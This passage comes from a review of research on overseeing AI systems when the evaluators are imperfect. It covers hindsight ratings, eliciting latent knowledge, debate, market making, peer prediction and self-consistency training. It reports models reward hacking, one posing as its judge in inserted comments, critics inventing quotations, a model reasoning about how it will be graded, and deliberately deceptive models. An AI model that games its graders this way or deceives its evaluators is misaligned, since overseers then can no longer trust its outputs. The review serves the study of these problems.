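The evidence is clearer that long training against an imperfect evaluator can ruin accuracy. In an experiment from *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to write solutions that would get favourable answers from an evaluating model. Accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply while the reward kept rising, much as in the table of persuasive answers above. The model had found ways to get a "Yes" for wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse, which suggests that spot checks can help, at least on problems with known answers.

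Developers can also average several reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats each reward as an answer's true value plus an error. Picking the answer with the highest reward therefore tends to select one whose error is in its favour. Publishing only the best of many private versions on Chatbot Arena has the same effect. If 100 answers are equally good and each reward has a typical error of 1 point, the highest reward will be about 2.5 points too high. Averaging four reward models with independent errors cuts the excess to about 1.25 points. If half of the error variance is common to all four, perhaps because they were trained on the same evaluators' judgments, the excess falls only to about 2.0 points. Another survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), concludes that averaging reduces the problem without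 removing it.

Developers have had some success in reducing sycophancy since the GPT-4o episode. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 5 model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which discourage good ideas and so are not much more useful than sycophantic ones.

Anthropic also found that another 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.8, tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. This seemed to affect its behaviour only modestly, and the model did better than its predecessor on most of Anthropic's alignment measures, including honesty when it worked as an agent. But the tendency is hard to study, because a model that works out what a grader will reward may behave well in the tests meant to detect it.

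### Rating the answer after its consequences

A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation hasn't yet used the product, so the rating depends on expectations the chatbot has just shaped. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting the rating later, when the customer knows how the purchase turned out.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and some bad advice would hurt people, so Liang and colleagues simulate what happens next. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, and another model works out the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed. The evaluator gives a rating only after that. The chatbot's claims don't enter the simulation of the outcome, so exaggerating a product's qualities can't make the result look better. The simulation may sometimes be wrong, but the chatbot can't influence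 those mistakes.

Liang and colleagues used a language model as the customer, the evaluator and the simulator during training. They then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. Each person's decision scored 1 if they bought the cheapest suitable product, less if they paid more than necessary, 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if the product was unsuitable.

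| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally well until they found out what they had bought. On average, those who used the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing. A user trial based on immediate ratings, as OpenAI's largely was, would not have detected the difference.

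Shopping is a favourable case because a television either has the required feature or doesn't, and the customer soon finds out. But people in the trial who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a chatbot that wrongly put them off a suitable product could still have got a good rating. Liang and colleagues also simulated a version that revealed all the relevant information, which should catch such mistakes. They accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. Career advice, for instance, plays out over years, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

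Hindsight helps only if the evaluator eventually sees the consequences. An AI system that controls what the evaluator sees could hide them permanently.

### Reporting what is true or what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, then carries out a plan whose predicted video people like. If a thief swaps the diamond for a good fake, the video looks fine. But to predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense have information about the swap. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the system to report such information.

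An obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a component that uses the system's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers can train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers remain truthful in harder cases.

Two different kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* expresses the system's own information in human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, which is when the developers most need an honest answer. A human simulator forecasts a reference opinion very well, as Ines would if she always predicted the reviewer's verdict and never gave her own view.

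Predictable mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 cases this way, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 980. Random mistakes don't favour either, because neither can predict them.

Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to favour the direct translator. For each one, they looked for any conceivable case in which it would fail, however unlikely. The table gives the main proposals:

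| Proposal | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Have someone operate the vault, try to fool viewers, then give the true answer | The operator knows about tricks that a viewer would miss | The reporter could simulate a viewer who checks for every trick people know |
| Use AI assistants to expand people's knowledge | People could label harder cases correctly | The system may know things that people can't afford to discover |
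| Penalise complicated reporters | Simulating a person seems harder than translating | Translating the concepts of a very large system could be harder still |
| Penalise slow reporters | A translator can reuse calculations the system has already done | Working out what a person would conclude may not take long |
| Penalise reliance on the predicted video | An honest answer depends on the diamond, not the picture | It may be clear what people will believe before it is clear what will happen |
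| Penalise inconsistent answers | It is suspicious if tampering is reported only when people could notice it | The reporter could work out which answers will look consistent |

The second proposal covers methods such as debate between AI systems, which the next section discusses. Christiano and colleagues argue that even debate that worked perfectly might not be enough if the assistants needed far more computing power than the original system to explain everything that system had learned. They saw more promise in penalising slow reporters, especially when combined with consistency checks. The counterexamples show that the proposals come without a guarantee, not that they would usually fail. Christiano and colleagues wanted a guarantee because a method that works on today's systems might stop working on much more capable ones.

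They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, but the problem is still open. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since formalized part of the argument. It defines an answer as honest if the system considers it the most probable. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a model trains on the labels. If the engineer makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict, every model that performs as well as possible will reproduce the engineer's judgments. Even if all the labels are correct, the model may learn to predict the engineer instead of reporting honestly if the engineer would misjudge some code outside the training set.

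That result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers methods that evaluate a system only by its behaviour and don't favour any one of several systems that perform equally well. It might not apply to a method that examines a system's internal workings, or to a training process that happens to favour honest systems. Friedl and colleagues don't estimate how often a dishonest system would result. They also assume that people and the system describe the world with the same set of variables, which leaves out the harder cases in Christiano and colleagues' report.

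Attempts to detect deception from a model's internal activity have had mixed results so far. One *probe*, a small program that looks for signs of deception in that activity, was tested on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It scored 99.3% at detecting the flawed code, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues later tried a similar probe on the model that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF, and it did little better than guessing.

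Other researchers compare models' stated probabilities with their behavior. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks a model for a probability and, in a separate conversation, for a decision on the same case. If the probability reflects all the model's information about the case, adding the decision shouldn't improve predictions of the truth. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that a single stated probability from the best models was over 90% as useful for prediction as an estimate of the model's beliefs based on many of its responses. Weaker models did much worse.

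This is good news for anyone who wants forecasts from strong models, since asking them directly seems to recover most of what guides their other answers. It doesn't solve the diamond problem, because a model would also pass a consistency test if it based both its statements and its actions on what a person would believe.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to use the model's ability to predict evaluators. During training, developers tell the model how reliable each evaluator is, from poor to good. When they later use the model, they ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. They hope the model will learn how judgments change as oversight improves and continue the pattern. But developers can train it only on evaluations they can carry out, so the model could instead learn to satisfy a very careful person who can still be fooled.

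## Does hearing AI systems argue bring the judge closer to the truth?

In two recent trials, people judged factual claims more accurately after reading AI systems argue for opposite answers. AI judges have benefited less consistently, and some became less accurate. Proponents hope an opposing system will point out errors the judge would miss, so that the judge doesn't approve a wrong answer because it is persuasive.

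### Predicting where a person will end up

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed in *AI safety via market making* (2020) to train a model to predict what a person would think after hearing all the relevant arguments. For a Yes/No question, the method has four steps:

1. One model, the predictor, forecasts the probability the person will give at the end.
2. A second model, the arguer, writes an argument meant to change that forecast as much as possible, in either direction.
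3. The predictor takes in the argument and forecasts again. The bigger the change, the more the arguer earns.
4. The models repeat this until the forecast settles. The person then reads all the arguments and gives a probability, and the developers score every one of the predictor's forecasts against it.

Suppose the question is whether a paper's claim about a tutoring programme is sound, and the predictor starts at 0.60:

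| Round | The arguer's point | Forecast before | Forecast after | Arguer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The paper left out pupils who quit the programme | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Counting those pupils, most of the gain remains | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 3 | The study covered only one city | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

The reviewer reads all three points and ends at 0.70. The cross-entropy penalties for the predictor's four forecasts (0.60, 0.35, 0.70 and 0.68) are then 0.63, 0.86, 0.61 and 0.61. The forecast of 0.35 gets the largest penalty because the predictor reacted to the first point without allowing for the reply. With training, it should learn to expect such replies. The process is stable once the predictor forecasts about 0.70 from the start and nothing the arguer can find changes that forecast. The developers then discard the arguer and use the predictor alone.

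The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can also release evidence. If a Yes contract costs 60 cents and the trader has evidence that will lower the price to 35, they can buy No at 40 cents, publish the evidence, and sell at 65. If the price doesn't move when such traders are in the market, presumably nobody has evidence that would shift it, and the price then reflects arguments that nobody has needed to make.

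The arguer has a reason to give the reviewer evidence she lacks, which addresses one of Omar's difficulties. But the predictor still learns to forecast the reviewer's opinion, which is only as good as her ability to weigh what she reads.

### Judging one disputed step

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Developers train both systems to win. The method relies on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

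The judge doesn't have to follow the whole case. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a single step, which depends on a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent answers that a different version is installed. The judge can check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

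A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that market making loses this advantage. Suppose the question is the total of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can only add two at a time. In a debate, one system claims a total and says what each half of the list adds up to. If the total is wrong, at least one of those two sums is wrong too, so the opponent picks that half and they repeat the process. After ten steps they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up. In market making, the judge has no reason to believe a claim about half the list, so the arguer would have to take her through all 1,023 additions.

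Hubinger replied that the arguer could cite the predictor's own answers for the two halves of the list. If the predictor is right about every shorter list, one addition exposes a wrong total, and the same reasoning extends from single numbers to lists of any length. The commenter objected that this asks the judge to trust answers she can't check. The predictor could support 2 + 5 = 8 with 8 − 5 = 2 and vice versa, and she wouldn't notice if the sums were long enough. Rare mistakes also accumulate. If each of the 1,023 additions has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%.

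Another participant expected correct answers to spread from simple cases to harder ones during training. That seems reasonable for arithmetic, but it's hard to identify the simpler cases for a question about something like foreign policy.

### Bad arguments and missing ones

A person may stop changing her mind without being right. Hubinger's main defence is that a misleading argument earns the arguer a reward only once, because the arguer can earn another in the next round by exposing it and moving the forecast back. He would also let the arguer question a saved copy of the model that made an earlier argument, and inspect its internal workings for signs of a lie. He accepts that some false arguments might still convince people who had heard every rebuttal. He thinks market making is probably better than debate in this respect, because it isn't limited to two sides, but he doesn't hold that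 view strongly.

One commenter imagined an argument that gives the person an extreme opinion and stops her from reading further, so that no rebuttal could reach her. The commenter added that debate seems to have the same weakness.

The arguer may also hold evidence back. In the tutoring example, it earns a reward of 0.60 by making its first two points separately. Making them together would earn only 0.10, because the forecast would move only from 0.60 to 0.70. Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar whenever their information changes your mind, and Paul Christiano gave up on the idea because the liar would hand over the information in tiny pieces.

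Hubinger's answer is to make both models *myopic*, so that each optimizes only its reward for the current step. A myopic arguer should make every point on its chosen side at once. He thinks developers could check for this kind of myopia more easily than the kind debate needs, in which a model plans within one debate but not across several.

The commenter who raised the adding problem doubted that myopia would be enough. If the arguer always revealed everything, the predictor would learn to give the final answer immediately and the arguer would earn nothing. An arguer that revealed evidence only some of the time would keep the predictor uncertain and earn a little at each step. Hubinger replied that a properly myopic arguer would take the current predictor as given and ignore how its own habits had shaped the predictor's training. He admitted that nobody knew whether training could reliably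 produce such a model.

Even an honest arguer may run out of time to show the judge all the evidence. Suppose 60 of 100 coins have landed heads, but the judge can look at only ten. If six of those are heads, she might guess that half of the other 90 are too, and say 51. Even a predictor with access to the true number does best by forecasting 51, because it is scored against her answer. Questions about politics or ethics could take a person far longer to settle than anything in training, and Hubinger said he couldn't predict how the model would respond to them.

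### Claims that nobody can refute

Debate can fail when a dishonest system splits an easy question into hard ones. Suppose it claims that a huge number is prime. Both debaters can use a quick test to show that it isn't, but finding its factors could take centuries. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no actual factor. Its opponent can tell that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one to challenge. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it arose naturally in early debate experiments.

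Brown-Cohen and colleagues address it by changing the opponent's role. One system, the prover, splits the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each claim a probability. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low.

Suppose one of ten claims is false, neither system knows which, and the estimator gives each claim a probability of 0.9. In a simplified version of the rewards, a prover that picks a claim at random and says "too low" gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it gains nothing on average. A prover that knows a claim is true gains 0.1 every time it picks that claim.

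But an estimator can also defeat some good arguments by doubting every part a little. The method therefore guarantees success for an honest prover only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the question is whether most studies do. A 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the answer. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, a 1% doubt about each step could undermine the conclusion completely. The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

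Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that honesty is a winning strategy when arguments are stable. They also prove that a dishonest prover can't gain much on average, even if nobody can find the flaw in its argument. In July 2026 they corrected the main theorem, which had relied on a faulty definition of stability. Their bound on the estimator's computing needs still grows more than eightfold with each extra claim in a step, so each step can contain only a few claims. The proof also treats the judge's answers to the final small questions as true, so it doesn't protect against a biased judge.

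### A market without a person

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a version of market making on 16 language models. The same model played both roles. The predictor answered a question with a probability and its reasons, and the arguer then wrote one sentence meant to change that probability. The exchange ended after ten forecasts, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of each other. The questions covered common misconceptions, general knowledge and ethics.

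Between the models' first and last answers, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points for the GPT models, 5.0 for the Llama models and 6.1 for the Qwen models. Individual models varied widely. Llama 70B gained 17 points on that test, but GPT-OSS-20B's last answers were less accurate than its first on four of the five sets of questions.

This experiment was very different from Hubinger's proposal. The predictor didn't have to forecast a person's final view, and neither model was trained on its rewards. The experiment tested whether a model improves its answers when it argues with itself. A better baseline would have let each model reconsider its answer the same number of times without an opponent. The stopping rule was also loose, since forecasts of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 would count as settled even though the answer had changed from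 No to Yes. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than debate's, but they don't break this down by model or test.

### Debates with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from early debate experiments. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer questions about long passages. Later experiments let the debaters see a passage that the judge couldn't, and debate then beat *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that under these conditions, debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat having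 the judge answer without one.

When a passage is hidden from the judge, a debater can easily help by quoting the relevant lines. Two newer trials with people hid no passage and recorded what the judges believed beforehand.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half with mainstream views of COVID-19 and half sceptics, judged claims about the disease. The AI advisers, both GPT-4o, had scientific sources to cite, and the judges could ask them questions. Carro and colleagues ran a larger trial with 507 people across several arrangements. Their judges read about obscure scientific and technical developments, and the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In both trials, the consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

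| Trial and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 trial, debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. A single adviser lowered accuracy by more than seven points among mainstream judges but raised it by five among sceptics. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was so much smaller among sceptics that it was statistically clear only for the mainstream group.

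How debate compares with consultancy depends on how often the consultant is wrong. From Rahman and colleagues' figures, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth, and in 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, consultancy would do as well as debate. Debate is therefore most useful when judges have serious doubts about the consultant's honesty or competence.

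The debate group in the second trial had a larger gain, 16 points, but it started below what guessing would give, so the two groups' final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% are a fairer comparison. Judging by the percentages, the groups probably had only about 90 and 80 people, which gives the nine-point difference a margin of error of about 15 points. The improvement within the debate group was statistically significant. Other participants answered a question related to the one debated and got 58.4% right, which could have been luck.

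Combining judges' verdicts helped more than having the judges talk to each other. When Carro and colleagues pooled verdicts within small groups of people and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Live discussion after a debate left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 62%.

### What the judge has to lack

AI judges benefited less from debate in the same study, even though they often knew more beforehand. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could have been due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge doesn't have. The models' training data probably included many of the facts, so the models had little to gain from debate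 and could still be talked out of a correct answer.

But a large gap between judge and debater isn't enough, as Gemma's result shows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked at what else matters. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming or visual logic problem, and a critic running on the same model said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, a fairer kind of consultancy, the strong model defended its own answer instead of an assigned one.

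Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. The judges' scores, which gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, rose by 14 to 16 points in those pairs, although one gain shrank to 7 points under a simpler prompt. In the other two pairs, the scores hardly changed. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. The size of the gap in problem-solving ability didn't explain which pairs benefited.

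In one of the unsuccessful pairs, without a critic, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. With a critic, this fell to 16–31%, because the judge tended to summarise the two sides instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could easily measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This suggests a shorter alternative to a full debate. One model answers, another criticises the answer once, and the judge checks the criticism.

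### Training against a critic

A critic that helps a judge assess finished answers may behave differently once developers reward it for winning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems while a weaker, fixed model judged its answers. The judge could solve only about 67% of the problems itself. In the baseline, the solver's reward came from the judge alone. In the debate version, a critic also learned to persuade the judge that the solver was wrong, and received whatever share of the reward the solver lost.

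Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. It also stayed near that peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

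This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words or fewer. In preliminary runs without a limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. They think debate training by default produces debaters that fool the judge, unless developers restrict them. In a similar experiment that year by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

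When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic began to bluff and invent quotations. Letting the solver reply kept the judge's verdicts more accurate and brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues had found that replies didn't help, but their critics hadn't trained against the judge. Replies may matter mainly once a critic has learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

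Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn to convince the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that opponents trying to persuade a weak judge demand too much of it. The paper proposes that the systems instead work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points the judge can verify.

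## Can AI systems be checked against each other without a trusted judge?

In experiments with small language models, researchers could expose a single dishonest model by comparing its answers with those of other models, without the correct answers or a judge who could evaluate the work. The comparison is much less reliable when half the models are dishonest, and it can't correct mistakes that the models share.

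### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question separately. To score one of them, the source, the researchers pick another, the target, and ask a third model how likely the target was to give its answer. This third model, the predictor, makes one estimate after reading the source's answer and another without it. The source earns

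ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

The models take turns as source and target, and each model's final score is its average as a source.

Suppose two models judge whether a claim is sound, with the same accuracy as Ines and Omar. Half the claims are sound, and each model is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. At first the predictor gives a 0.50 chance that the second model will say "sound". If the first model says "sound", this rises to 0.68. The first model then earns ln(0.68/0.50) = 0.31 if the second agrees and ln(0.32/0.50) = −0.45 if it doesn't. On average, the first model earns:

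| Behaviour | Expected score per claim |
|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.07 |
| The first lies and the second is honest | −0.21 |
| Both always say "sound", and the predictor has noticed | 0 |
| Both always say "sound", and the predictor hasn't noticed | 0.31 |
| Both are honest but always make the same mistakes, and the predictor has noticed | 0.69 |

Subtracting the second logarithm removes the reward for uninformative agreement, but only if the predictor has learned how the models behave. In the experiments, the predictor first reads three earlier questions with both models' answers, which gives it some chance to learn this.

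Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea by asking how many times a circle of radius 1 turns when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The right answer is four, though the obvious one is three. Someone who knows this can guess that other people will say three, while someone who says three has no reason to expect anyone to say four. A well-informed answer should therefore help predict a badly informed one more than the reverse.

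### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem shows that if the models and the predictor share a common prior, honest answers and predictions form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. An honest source's expected score equals the *mutual information* between its answer and the target's, which measures how much knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about the other. A model that alters its answer may lose some of this information but can't add any.

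The proof assumes that each model can alter only its own honest answer. It doesn't cover models that coordinate through something they can all see, as Ines and Omar could with a paper's length. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems deal with a model that deceives alone, and leave collusion to later research.

The second theorem drops the common prior. The models' and predictors' priors instead come independently from the same population. The theorem also needs a limit, I, on how strongly two models' answers can be associated, and a limit, L, on how much two priors can differ. With probability at least 1 − δ, no model can then gain more than ε by lying, provided that the number of models and the number of predictors are both at least

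16(I + L)/ε × ln((I + L)/ε + K/δ),

where K is the number of possible answers.

For a Yes/No question with I and L both equal to 1, ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the formula gives about 1,300 models and as many predictors. For written answers of up to 1,023 characters, with the same I and L, it gives about 1.6 million of each. The main experiments used about four models and one predictor, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about them, though it is a reason to expect larger and more varied groups to work better.

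### A small predictor against larger liars

The test set had 37,079 questions across 85 domains, including maths, medicine, law and philosophy. The models had to write out their answers even when the original question was multiple choice. Qiu and colleagues used the correct answers only to check their results.

In the training experiment, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then scored answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was told to deceive, and trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The predictor had only 135 million parameters. The damaged model recovered most of its lost accuracy, and more than it did when trained on the ratings of a judge with seven billion parameters.

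In other tests, honest and deceptive copies of a model answered the same questions, and the researchers measured how well the scores distinguished them. When the deceivers were 5 to 20 times the size of the model acting as judge, the judge's ratings distinguished them less well than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the deceivers were more than 100 times the size of the predictor.

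Weaker predictors often did better than strong ones. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to weak predictors relying more on the source's answer because they can't solve the problem themselves, so a misleading answer makes their forecasts worse. But performance didn't fall steadily as predictors got larger. When the models were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a predictor with 0.36 billion parameters gave the honest copy the higher score on 79% of questions, compared with 44% for a predictor with three billion parameters and 74% for one the same size as the models.

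Telling honest models from dishonest ones is also easier than telling right answers from wrong ones. This table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters of the predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
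| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest predictor, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. The explanation above could account for a correlation near zero, but not a negative one. Asking the largest judge directly gave the best result in the table. Peer prediction therefore seems most useful when no available judge can match the models, which is also when people will find it hardest to check whether it is working.

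Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

### When half the models lie

Most of the deceivers were following instructions to give false but convincing answers. The exception was a question-answering model that Wen, Zhong and colleagues had made misleading through ordinary RLHF, and weak predictors also worked against it. But none of these models was optimizing its peer prediction score. Even in the training experiment, the model learned from answers that the researchers had already scored, so it could not search for new ones that would fool the predictor. Letting a model search for such answers during training is an important test to run, given what happened when other models trained for longer against weak judges.

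Qiu and colleagues varied the number of liars among four copies of Llama. With a seven-billion-parameter predictor, a single liar scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three liars scored better than them. With a much smaller predictor, a liar could on average raise its score by switching to honesty, even when three of the four copies lied. This was a mild test of collusion, because the liars had the same instructions but no way to agree on a false answer.

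Peer prediction also gives a model no incentive to report information that only it has. Suppose one model finds a flaw in a proof that every other model has missed. If mentioning the flaw doesn't help predict what the others will report, the model gets no reward for mentioning it. In slides on the method, Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group so large and varied that no model can be sure it is the only one with a piece of information, but they describe this as a heuristic, not a robust solution. This seems a serious gap for overseeing very capable models, since the information people most need may be information that only one model has.

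In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang et al. (2026) break a draft summary into separate claims, check whether each source supports each claim, and use a similar peer prediction score to filter out unreliable sources. They report more accurate summaries.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models answer maths problems in turn, each reading the earlier answers, and used the final answer as the reference. They then trained each model on its own answer, adjusting the size of the update by how much that answer had helped to predict the final one. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the test. It isn't obvious why this worked, because the published formula reinforces an answer most when it helped least to predict the final one.

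### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Developers can also check a model's answers against each other, without using other models. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each problem 64 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. They trained the model on the test problems but never showed it the correct answers. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a broader set of maths problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science questions.

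Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over four wrong answers. The right answer will almost certainly win a vote among 64 attempts, and training on that result will make it more common. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, that answer will usually win and become more common instead. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training drives a model towards its most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that more samples can stabilise the vote but can't correct a wrong majority.

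The method still raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points across 42 combinations of models and benchmarks in *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026). The paper's own version, which also takes into account how similar the reasoning is and how confident the model is, raised it by 21.7 points.

Longer training can destroy these gains. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on majority-vote rewards at first worked about as well as training on the correct answers. But on a collection of 17,398 maths problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem.

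*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model's answers to two science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 when asked for the maximum speed of a wheel. It received the full reward both times because all its attempts agreed.

This is uninformative agreement, and subtracting the agreement expected by chance should remove any reward for it. But the model could still become more confident in a different wrong answer to each problem.

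Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, at a point chosen by a form of spot check on a small set of problems with known answers. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, other safeguards detect when correct answers are disappearing from a model's attempts and intervene before a wrong majority takes hold, but the reward still depends on the answers the model already tends to produce.

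### Labels that fit together

Instead of making a model agree with itself on one question, developers can look for answers to many questions that make sense together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their version *internal coherence maximization*. A program searches for a set of labels with a high score on

α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions).

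The first part of the score is a sum of log probabilities, weighted by α. The contradictions are simple, such as labelling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. The search starts with eight randomly labelled examples, then adds and revises labels one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on the model's own labels |
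|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Which of two answers is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The reference labels in the last row came from individual people, and the model did slightly better without them. People were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so their labels would have been a poor way to draw out the model's abilities.

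Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet using a reward model built from such labels. On average, it scored about as well as one trained on Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another reward model assigned the scores, so the comparison still relied on an AI evaluator.

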